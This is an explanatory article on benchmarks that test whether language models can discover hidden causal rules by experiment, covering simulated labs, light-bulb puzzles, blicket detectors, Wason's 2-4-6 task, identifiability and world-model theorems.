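# How language models are tested on discovering causal mechanisms by experiment

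## What the tests ask of a model

To test whether a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can do something like experimental science, researchers often build a small simulated system and withhold its rules. They let the model act on the system and watch what happens, then check whether it has worked out how the system behaves. A set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. The systems range from light bulbs and imaginary crystals to the altered physical laws of NewtonBench and the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions.

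In Turn On Lights, a task from *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the model has 200 moves to light every bulb in a set. Its only kind of move is to toggle a bulb. Hidden rules link the bulbs. For example, one switch may work only while two other bulbs are on, and another may turn off a neighbouring bulb. The model sees which bulbs are on after each move but never sees the rules, which stay fixed within a task and change from one task to the next. A simulated system like this, whose rules the model must infer by acting on it, is called a hidden environment.

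### Causes and interventions

The model usually has to find a causal mechanism in a hidden environment, meaning the rule by which some parts of a system produce changes in others. Someone who knows this rule can predict the results of actions that nobody has tried yet, which a pattern alone does not allow. For example, a person who has only ever watched barometers can forecast rain quite well, because a falling barometer goes with rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger brings no rain. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what follows.

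A structural causal model describes causal mechanisms using a graph, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly, and an equation for each effect. In a household's heating, for example, cold weather makes the boiler run longer, which raises the gas bill, so the graph has an arrow from weather to boiler hours and another from boiler hours to the bill. One equation gives the boiler hours for each outdoor temperature, and the other gives the bill as a standing charge plus a price for each hour. From the graph and equations, one can work out that capping the boiler at four hours a day would lower the bill but leave the weather unchanged.

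### One attempt from start to finish

*CAUSALAB* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more demanding test than the bulbs, puts a language model in an imaginary laboratory with two crystals. Each crystal has properties such as temperature and radiation, and a resonance frequency that depends on some of them. Both crystals obey the same structural causal model, which a program draws at random for every attempt. The language model can experiment on the first crystal and has to predict the resonance frequency of the second.

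The language model begins with a description of the controls that names the properties. In the standard version, the description also states that every relationship is linear, that no chain of causes loops back on itself, and that the laboratory's one device adjusts a single property at a time. The model also receives two earlier measurement records made under the same rules. It must find out which property affects which, and how strongly.

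Then it experiments, within a budget. For a system of *k* variables, counting the frequency, Yang and colleagues allow 4(*k* − 1) interventions, which makes 12 for four variables and 24 for seven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model sets radiation to 20 and reads a temperature of 20 and a frequency of 90. It raises radiation to 40, and the readings climb to 30 and 110. Two explanations fit. Radiation may warm the crystal and the warmth may raise the frequency, by the equation

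frequency = 50 + 2 × temperature.

Or radiation may act on the frequency directly, by

frequency = 70 + radiation,

and the warming is a side effect. Further settings of radiation will never separate these, because temperature moves in step with radiation every time. Leaving radiation at 40 and raising the temperature by 10 does separate them: the first equation predicts 130 and the second predicts 110.

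An intervention in this laboratory changes a property's baseline, but the property's other causes still affect it, just as the sun still warms a room when a space heater is on. A stricter kind of intervention, common in the theory of causation, would hold the temperature at one value regardless of the radiation.

After each result, the language model writes down its current guess in a fixed format: the arrows, an equation for the frequency, and the numbers in that equation. It may stop experimenting at any time. Once it opens the reactor that holds the second crystal, the device locks and the model can't go back to take more measurements. It then reads off the second crystal's properties, calculates a frequency and submits it. Yang and colleagues score the submitted frequency and, separately, how closely the arrows and numbers match the rules that the program drew.

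A language model only produces text, so software called a harness passes its choices to the laboratory, returns the results and keeps a record. Harnesses differ in ways that could affect a model's score. Yang and colleagues' harness shows the model its last data table and hypothesis at every step, with an instruction to carry both forward. Xu and colleagues' harness shows the model past moves and responses but leaves out its earlier reasoning.

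The trace is the record of one attempt, with every experiment, result and piece of written reasoning in order. In guidance from January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes the trace from the outcome. An agent may write in its trace that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a model may write that it has found the law, but the outcome is whether that law is correct.

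### Finding a rule and applying one

Discovering a system's rules takes more than applying them. Xu and colleagues measured the difference by running Turn On Lights both with the logic hidden and with it printed in the instructions. The strongest models solved nearly every task when given the rules. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best-performing model, succeeded in 44% of attempts and GPT-5 in 28%, compared with 82% for people. The models' difficulty was therefore in discovering what the moves did, since they could plan well once they knew. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

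Choosing experiments is also a different task from analyzing data that someone else collected. A person with a thousand old gas bills can fit a formula to them but cannot find out what happens at a thermostat setting that no one ever used. An experimenter can try that setting, and so has to decide which settings to test and when there is enough data. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a series of well-chosen interventions in place of its own, its predictions improved but its account of what causes what got worse. It seems to have used the supplied results mainly to fit the final equation.

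### Earlier programs that found laws

Programs were finding laws in data decades before language models existed. Langley's *BACON* (1977) describes the first well-known one, which took measurements in an artificial two-dimensional universe where objects moved according to laws the programmer had set. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) gives the three rules BACON used to relate two quantities. If the quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that the quantity is always constant. The program then applies the same procedure to each newly computed quantity.

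Three made-up planets, in a table that Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, reproduce in a slightly longer form, show how far this gets:

| Planet | Distance *D* | Period *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) rise together, so the program computes *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. Because *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979) reports that a later version also recovered forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

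BACON ran experiments of a sort. It could set some quantities and request the resulting values of others, but it went through every combination of the values its users suggested, and its observations never changed what it measured next. Langley and Zytkow themselves consider this a serious limitation.

A harsher criticism is that people had done much of the discovering beforehand. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that BACON's makers admitted to contriving the planetary numbers above to fit the law exactly. For the law of refraction, they gave the program the sines of the angles, although recognizing that sines matter is a large part of the discovery. Ptolemy's refraction tables, the main authority for centuries, fit a simple quadratic formula perfectly, so a program using them would have found the wrong law. Heeffer accepts that BACON can find some laws in the data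 it gets, but he disputes the claim that it explains how scientists actually made their discoveries. His point about preparation also applies to newer tests. Yang and colleagues tell the model that all relationships are linear, which rules out many possibilities before the first experiment.

Miller and Banerjee rebuilt BACON and compared it with PySR, a modern program for the same purpose. BACON recovered the underlying relationship more accurately on small, noisy datasets, but PySR did better on larger ones.

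In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) worked only from fixed tables. Each row lists input values and the output of an unknown formula, and the task, known as symbolic regression, is to find that formula. Trying all formulas in order of length could take longer than the age of the universe, so their program first simplifies the problem. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, starts with nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Matching the physical units reduces these to six. The program then trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula and uses it to test whether the output depends only on the difference between two inputs. This is true of two pairs, so replacing each pair with its difference leaves four inputs. The remaining formula splits into two factors, which the program solves one at a time.

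AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*; earlier software had recovered 71 of them. It uses a neural network because the data table seldom contains the exact comparison the program needs. A program that could run experiments would measure it directly. Experts still have to prepare the data for such methods, above all by choosing the coordinates, according to *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025).

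With language models, researchers could try to test the whole cycle at once. Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DISCOVERYWORLD*, built a virtual world in which an agent (a language model that takes actions) has to form a hypothesis, design and run experiments, draw a conclusion and act on it. Its 120 tasks cover eight topics, from dating artefacts to finding out why the colonists on another planet fall ill. In one task the agent measures crystals with several instruments, has to discover that only the densitometer reading matters, and fits the equation

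frequency = 96 × reading + 102

in order to start a reactor. CausaLab's laboratory runs on the same software.

Jansen and colleagues score whether the agent finished the task, how many of the relevant steps it took, and whether its notes contain the right explanation. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the most successful one finished 38% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hardest. Eleven scientists with a master's degree or doctorate, who were not given the easy tasks, finished 66% on average. Some of the agents' trouble had nothing to do with science. In separate checks of everyday skills, they mostly failed to get through doors or reach a named room, although Jansen and colleagues had added teleportation to help them move around.

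### Why the worlds are invented, and what a score leaves open

Jansen and colleagues gave cost as their reason for simulating experiments. Real experiments are expensive and often infeasible, and a system built around one laboratory tends to encourage skills that only that laboratory needs. In an invented world, evaluators write the law themselves, so they can compare a model's version with it term by term, which nobody can do for a living cell. Language models have also learned from physics textbooks, so one that reports Galileo's law after three experiments with falling balls may be remembering it. Drawing a new law for every attempt prevents models from relying on a remembered law. Jansen and colleagues instead kept their world realistic so that background knowledge would help, which is closer to how scientists work but makes the scores harder to interpret.

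The first of three questions to ask about a score in any of these tests is whether the model found the right law. A correct final answer doesn't show that it did. In DiscoveryWorld, some human scientists who got stuck resorted to brute force, such as trying every possible crystal frequency, which can start the reactor without revealing the equation. The scientists averaged 66% for finishing the task and 55% for explanation.

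Another problem is that a model may remember the law instead of inferring it. Psychologists had the same problem with human subjects. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) describes an experiment in which fourteen people looked for a law in Kepler's data on the planets' distances from the sun and orbital periods, without knowing where the numbers came from or what they measured. Four found it. If the columns had been labelled, anyone who remembered the law from school could have written it down without looking at the data.

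A player who toggles bulbs at random for 200 moves will sometimes light them all, so a success rate above zero does not by itself show that a model has learned anything about the bulbs. Xu and colleagues found that weaker models often did worse than a random player.

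## What experiments can and cannot reveal in principle

To interpret a model's score, we need to know whether any experimenter could have found the rule. Sometimes nobody could, because two different rules would give the same results in every permitted experiment. A rule is identifiable if unlimited data of the permitted kind would leave it as the only candidate. Identifiability depends on what the experimenter is allowed to do, and observation alone is often not enough to identify the rule.

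### Why watching is not enough

Take CausaLab's imaginary crystals, and suppose that someone can read their radiation, temperature and frequency but cannot touch the controls. Across many crystals, all three quantities tend to rise and fall together. Among crystals at the same temperature, however, knowing the radiation doesn't help to predict the frequency. Three different graphs produce exactly this pattern, so more records of the same sort will not separate them. Setting the temperature by hand and watching the other two quantities will:

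| Graph | Does radiation respond? | Does frequency respond? |
|---|---|---|
| radiation → temperature → frequency | no | yes |
| frequency → temperature → radiation | yes | no |
| radiation ← temperature → frequency | yes | yes |

Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that knowing exactly how often two variables take each pair of values is not generally enough to tell which one causes the other. Extra assumptions about how the data arise can sometimes settle the question.

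Observation alone can reveal the direction of some arrows. Suppose that radiation and frequency both affect temperature and have no other connection. The two are then unrelated across all crystals but related among crystals at the same temperature. If a crystal is hot and its radiation is low, for example, its frequency probably explains the heat. A variable with two such causes is called a collider, and its pattern differs from the one shared by the three graphs in the table.

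### How many experiments a graph requires

Three variables have 25 possible causal graphs if no chain of causes loops back on itself. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments it takes to find the true graph for any number of variables. Each experiment randomizes one or more variables, which cuts every arrow pointing into them, so it shows what a randomized variable affects but hides what affects it.

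Their example has three arrows: *Y* → *X*, *X* → *Z* and *Y* → *Z*. The experimenter, who doesn't know this, first randomizes *X* and sees *Z* change, so *X* affects *Z*. *X* and *Y* are now unrelated overall but related among cases with the same *Z*, so *Z* is a collider and *Y* also affects *Z*. Whether *Y* affects *X* remains unknown, because randomizing *X* would have removed any such effect. The experimenter then randomizes *Y*, sees *X* change, and knows the whole graph after two experiments.

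Eberhardt and colleagues show that *N* − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal relations among *N* variables when each experiment randomizes one variable. In the worst case, that many are necessary, even if the experimenter chooses each experiment based on earlier results. If the experimenter may randomize several variables at once, the number falls to log₂(*N*) + 1, rounded down. For seven variables, that means three experiments instead of six, and for 100 variables, seven instead of 99.

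Testing many pairs of variables at the same time reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment that randomizes exactly one variable of a pair can show an arrow from that variable to the other. Each pair also needs a second test, which randomizes either the other variable or neither of them. Randomizing both reveals nothing about an arrow between them. Three experiments are enough for seven variables numbered in binary from 000 to 110. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so at least one experiment randomizes only one of the pair, and the other experiments always supply the second test. An eighth variable, numbered 111, would be randomized every time, so eight variables need an extra round of observation in which nothing is randomized.

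CausaLab allows 24 interventions for seven variables, four times the six experiments this result requires, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment supplies enough data to show without error which variables are related, whereas each CausaLab intervention supplies only one set of readings and leaves the arrows into the adjusted property in place. The model also needs its readings to work out the equations. Eberhardt and colleagues further assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones and that there is no feedback. Their figures are minimums for the worst case, and someone with prior knowledge of the graph may need fewer experiments.

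### Information gain on a machine with four objects

Some experiments are worth more than others. To compare them, start from the hypothesis space, which is the set of rules that could be true before any experiment. If the rules are all equally likely, the information gain of a result, in bits, is

log₂(hypotheses before the result / hypotheses after it).

A result that halves the list of possible explanations gives one bit of information. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for experiments on a machine that switches on when the right objects are placed on it. Two of the four objects are causes. Under the AND rule, both causes must be on the machine to switch it on, and under the OR rule, either one is enough.

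Suppose the learner knows that exactly two of the four objects are causes. Four objects form six pairs, and each pair could work under either rule, which makes 12 hypotheses, or log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits of uncertainty. Each test has two possible results, so three tests can produce only eight patterns of results. That is too few to tell 12 hypotheses apart, so no strategy can guarantee the right answer with fewer than four tests.

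The first test determines how many hypotheses the learner can rule out at once. If the four objects are A, B, C and D, and the learner places A and B on the machine, it switches on under six of the 12 hypotheses. Five of these are OR hypotheses, covering every possible pair of causes except C and D, and the sixth is the AND hypothesis in which A and B are the causes. If the learner places A alone, the machine switches on under only three hypotheses, the OR hypotheses in which A is one of the causes.

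| Objects in first test | Hypotheses left if on | Hypotheses left if off | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Two | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Three | 9 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Four | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The expected gain is the average of the gains from the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. With one object, the machine has a one-in-four chance of switching on, which gives log₂(12/3) = 2 bits, and a three-in-four chance of staying off, which gives log₂(12/9) = 0.42 bits. The average is 0.81 bits. Placing all four objects is not a discriminating experiment, meaning one whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. The machine switches on under every hypothesis, so the expected gain is zero.

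Suppose the causes are A and C, under AND. The learner tests A and B together, and the machine stays off. This leaves six hypotheses: C and D under OR, and every pair except A and B under AND. Next the learner tests A, B and D together. The machine stays off again, which leaves only the three pairs that include C, all under AND. The learner then tests A and C together, the machine switches on, and one hypothesis remains. The three tests yield 1, 1 and 1.58 bits, which add up to the original 3.58 bits of uncertainty.

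That run was lucky, since a different result on the third test would have left two hypotheses and required a fourth test. But a learner who starts with a pair and chooses the later tests well always finishes within four. A learner who starts with a single object may need more than four, because if the machine stays off, nine hypotheses remain, and three more tests can separate at most eight.

A learner who doesn't know how many objects are causes has more hypotheses to consider than one who does. Samiei and colleagues count 16 possible sets of causes and two possible rules, AND and OR, which makes 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits. In their study, both people and language models needed more tests under AND than under OR.

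No experiment can distinguish some of those 32 hypotheses from each other. If A is the only cause, "all the causes are present" and "any of the causes is present" are the same condition, so AND and OR give identical results in every possible test. If a benchmark accepted only one of them as correct, a model would have to guess which. The same problem arises in fault-finding when two faults would produce the same symptoms under every available check.

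### Many laws fit the same data

On the four-object machine, the learner has a short list of rules and can cross them off. Without such a list, any finite set of data fits endlessly many laws. Suppose a model measures a crystal's frequency at temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 and gets 70, 90 and 110. One law that fits is

frequency = 50 + 2*T*,

where *T* is the temperature. Another is

frequency = 50 + 2*T* + (*T* − 10)(*T* − 20)(*T* − 30).

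The added term is zero at all three temperatures, so the measurements support both laws equally. At 40 degrees the first law predicts 130 and the second predicts 6,130. Measuring there would rule out at least one of them, but someone could then create a new rival by multiplying the added term by (*T* − 40). Unlike AND and OR with a single cause, any two of these laws differ at some temperature, and an experiment there would distinguish them. But no finite series of experiments can eliminate every rival.

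The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though the two claims differ about unexamined emeralds. Mentioning a date in its definition doesn't disqualify "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that logical form alone cannot separate good predictions from bad ones. He preferred "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions.

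Evaluators know which law they wrote into a hidden environment, but the model has only its measurements and whatever it knows or assumes about the kind of law to expect. If evaluators tell the model that every relationship is linear, as in CausaLab's standard version, that rules out the cubic law above, and they can fairly mark 50 + 2*T* as the only correct answer. If they tell it nothing about the kind of law, the mark depends partly on whether the model favors the same laws as they do. A language model trained on human writing probably shares many of their preferences, so this may seldom matter, but it matters more when evaluators deliberately choose a strange law. A model that reports a simpler law may have reasoned well from its data, and its mistake, if it made one, was failing to test the settings where the two laws differ.

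### Whether competent behaviour proves knowledge of the rules

Many tests, especially games, record only whether the model reached a goal and don't require it to state a law. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that success can sometimes prove that an agent has learned how its environment works, but the theorems require far more success than one benchmark score records.

The 2024 theorem, by Richens and Everitt, concerns an agent that makes a single decision, such as a bet, and must keep deciding well after someone intervenes on its environment. Suppose the agent bets on whether a lamp is on, without seeing it. Closing a switch turns the lamp on with an unknown probability *p*. Tell the agent that someone will turn the lamp on directly with probability *q*, and will otherwise close the switch. The chance that the lamp is on is then

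*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*,

and an agent that bets optimally changes from "off" to "on" when this passes one half. If the agent changes its bet at *q* = 0.375, then *p* must be 0.2. Repeating the procedure with the switch open gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the switch affects the lamp. An outsider can thus work out a causal fact from the agent's bets alone.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, asking an agent enough questions about what it would do after an intervention is sufficient to recover the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the recovered graph is approximate and may lack the weaker arrows. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for making good decisions after such interventions.

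Richens and Everitt's proof makes strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe, and with random mixtures of these interventions. It must also know which intervention has taken place. Its own decision must not affect the environment, which excludes tests like Turn On Lights, where every move changes the bulbs. Richens and Everitt expect their proof to extend to such cases, because they made this last assumption mainly for simplicity.

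In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of all these probabilities. They again use bets to find the probabilities. Suppose a door opens with some fixed probability at each push. The agent must push it ten times and choose at the start between two goals, "it opens at most *k* times" and "it opens more than *k* times". If a competent agent chooses "more than" when *k* is 2 and "at most" when *k* is 3, the door probably opens about three times in ten.

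In the theorem, the agent must handle every goal made of up to *n* steps in sequence, including choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, its actions then determine an estimate whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *δ* = 0.1 and a transition happens half the time, the estimate could be off by 0.25 with goals of ten steps and by 0.07 with goals of 101 steps. If the transition happens 1% of the time, the estimate could still be off by about 1.5 percentage points at 101 steps. That is more than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that transition. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next state even if none of the probabilities can be inferred from its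 choices.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and does not choose its actions at random. It shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The model also doesn't always include causal direction. If two variables change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one causes the other, so an agent can pass all these tests without knowing the arrows of a structural causal model.

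Later work has removed some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the environment, and reduces the number of goals they must master. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, which is closer to what benchmarks report, though the average must cover goals that probe every transition. It also shows that the recovered model predicts the effects of actions but does not in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. When the agent sees only part of the environment, different hidden rules can lead to the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length.

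A more basic objection is that real agents may never meet the 2025 theorem's condition for long goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any suboptimal agent of a common type will, for any *δ* below 1, fail the condition on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of a hundred independent steps does only 37% as well as possible on the whole sequence. The agent may still have accurate knowledge of parts of its environment. Lu and colleagues check one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition, and obtain tighter error bounds for the transitions that pass. Elsewhere in the environment, the agent's behaviour is also compatible with a wrong model. Richens and colleagues' own experiment, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, was more encouraging.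 Their agents failed some goals completely, but the recovered probabilities were accurate on average.

A single benchmark score usually measures success at one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives how much an outsider learns about an environment from seeing an agent's complete set of choices, when those choices are the best possible for one fixed reward. If every environment was equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the choices provide about a fortieth of a bit for each. A score provides less, because it records only whether the model succeeded, not what it would have done in every state.

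The theorems also compare the agent with one that knows the environment from its first move. A language model in a hidden environment starts without knowing the rules and spends much of the attempt learning them, so its score combines moves made before and after it understood them. A low score can't show that the model failed to learn the rules, since it may have learned them late or planned badly. To use these results, evaluators would have to let the model finish exploring and then set it many new goals in the same environment. In Turn On Lights, for instance, they could ask for particular patterns of lit bulbs, then disable one switch, tell the model which one, and ask again.

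## Small rule-finding experiments taken from psychology

Psychologists were asking people to discover hidden rules decades before language models existed, and researchers have adapted two of their experiments to test models. In one, a machine lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. In the other, the player is given three numbers and has to discover the rule they fit. Both games are short and need no scientific knowledge. Psychologists have recorded how people play them, so researchers can compare both the experiments and the answers of models with those of people.

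### The blicket detector

The four-object machine used earlier to explain information gain is a version of the blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. "Blicket" is a made-up name for an object that can make the machine light up and play music. One blicket is enough under the OR rule, but the AND rule requires all of them together.

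In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five played freely with a virtual detector and three objects. On average, they lit up the detector within half a minute but continued experimenting, for a total of about three minutes. Some children had first watched demonstrations of one machine that followed an AND rule and another that followed an OR rule. These children tried about 5.4 different combinations of objects, compared with 3.8 for children whose demonstrations had left the rules unclear.

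The first language models tested with the detector did no experiments. Instead, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave GPT-3 and PaLM a text description of the machine and a full set of results. When the text included examples of both rules, the models nearly always recognized which one the new machine followed. GPT-3 was much worse at picking out the blickets, and in one case it named the right object along with six wrong ones. The same researchers also trained programs by trial and error for up to three million steps. Those programs learned the rules they practised on but failed on rules held back from training.

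In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models run the experiments in a text game. A model moves one object on or off the machine at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then says whether each object is a blicket. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule. The AND rule was no harder in principle, because a program that always took the action with the highest expected information gain found the blickets every time under both rules. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes ruled out hypotheses more slowly than a program that moved objects at random.

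A model can fail this game by running poor experiments or by misreading good ones. To tell these apart, GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model records collected by the information-gain program. These records ruled out all but one answer. Under AND, all the models did better with them than with records GPT-4o had collected, so poor experiments explain some of the failures. But even with the program's records, only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR.

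Adults show the same preference for OR. In an experiment that GX-Chen and colleagues repeated with models, the learner first sees evidence that a machine needs two objects at once, then sees ambiguous results for new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds tend to apply the AND rule to the new objects, while adults tend to go back to OR. Most models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models learned the preference from text that adults wrote, which is plausible, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it. The preference isn't irrational in itself, because causes that work alone may well be more common in everyday life, and a learner with ambiguous evidence needs some initial assumption. It is a mistake to keep that assumption after results rule OR out, as GPT-4o did.

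The researchers had the model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. This significantly reduced the gap between the two rules.

### What people gain from running their own tests

The adults who did badly with AND in earlier experiments had only watched someone else's demonstrations. Samiei and colleagues asked whether they would do better if they could experiment. They recruited 306 adults and split them into three groups of 102, with half of each group facing an AND machine and half an OR machine. People in the first group tested whatever they liked on a machine with four objects. Each person in the second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. People in the third group proposed tests of their own but saw the results of a partner's tests instead. Under AND, they scored as follows:

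| Group | Identified the exact causes | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ran their own tests and saw the results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched a partner's tests and results | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw a partner's results | 12% | 57% |

The experimenters did better than the watchers even though both saw the same evidence. This is probably because people choose tests to settle whatever they are unsure about at that moment, so the watchers saw tests chosen to settle someone else's doubts. Proposing tests without seeing their results didn't help, and it may even have distracted people, since those who did this identified the causes far less often than those who only watched.

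Samiei and colleagues also had six language models act as experimenters, with 24 games under each rule. A game counted as a success only if the model named exactly the right objects and the right rule.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
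| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |

The 24 games used six arrangements of the causes, each repeated four times, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 also did better than the average adult under the AND rule. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers, whom they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

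AND takes longer partly because the obvious first strategy, testing the four objects one at a time, doesn't identify the causes. Under OR, those four tests reveal all the causes. Under AND with two or more causes, the machine stays off all four times. That rules out OR but leaves 11 possibilities, because any set of two or more objects could be the causes. No strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests. Adults who solved the AND machine used 11.2 tests on average, and GPT-5 used 10.4 in the games it solved.

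OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since these tests, and those may have less trouble with AND rules. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Dhole (2026) later included the blicket detector in a set of tests called BabyReasoningBench and found that smaller language models improve with size but remain far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task and confirmation bias

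In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 people to work out a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted. They could propose other sets of three numbers, called triples, and he would tell them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. People tended to think of a narrower rule, such as "even numbers going up by two", and to test it with a triple like 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both rules, so Wason's yes gave them no reason to change their minds. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six people got the rule right at their first announcement, and 21 got it eventually.

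Wason's result became a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that could overturn it. He measured it by comparing two kinds of test. A compatible test is a triple that fits the person's current guess, and an incompatible test is one that the guess rules out. The measure is

I:C = incompatible tests / compatible tests,

so a ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. People whose first announcement was right had an average ratio of 1.79. For the others it was 0.24.

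Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a similar game. The model sees one triple that fits the hidden rule. It then goes through 45 turns, and in each one it states its current guess, proposes a new triple and learns whether that triple fits. The starting triple always fits several plausible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". Jhaveri and colleagues calculate the ratio over all of a model's games together:

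I:C = Σ *I*ₑ / Σ *C*ₑ,

where *I*ₑ and *C*ₑ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in game *e*, up to the first correct guess. An unsolved game contributes all 45 of its tests and a solved one usually contributes around ten, so the ratio mostly describes the games a model failed to solve.

The paper tests eight models but counts them as eleven, because three played both with and without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the eleven played 80 games. With plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's top figure of 78% is Gemini's score with an extra prompt. Every ratio was below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, so all the models mostly proposed triples that fitted their guesses.

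The model gets no feedback on whether a guess is right, and it succeeds if any guess in the 45 turns matches the rule, even one that it later drops. This criterion is more lenient than the one in Wason's experiment, where a person had to be confident enough to announce a rule.

Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games, but the ratio leaves a lot unexplained. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so the improvement didn't come from a greater tendency to test against the current guess.

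### Prompting models to look for counterexamples

Stronger evidence comes from changing how the models test their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions that psychologists had used to help people with Wason's task. The first, Think-in-Opposites, is to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. Given 2, 4, 6, which are all even, the model might try three odd numbers. The second, Dual-Goal, gives one name to triples that fit the rule and another to those that don't, and the model has to find a rule for each.

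For models in thinking mode, average success rose from 42% to 56% with these instructions. Without thinking, average success started at about 19%, and Think-in-Opposites raised it by six percentage points while Dual-Goal lowered it by six. An instruction to seek counterexamples apparently helps only if the model can work out what would count as one.

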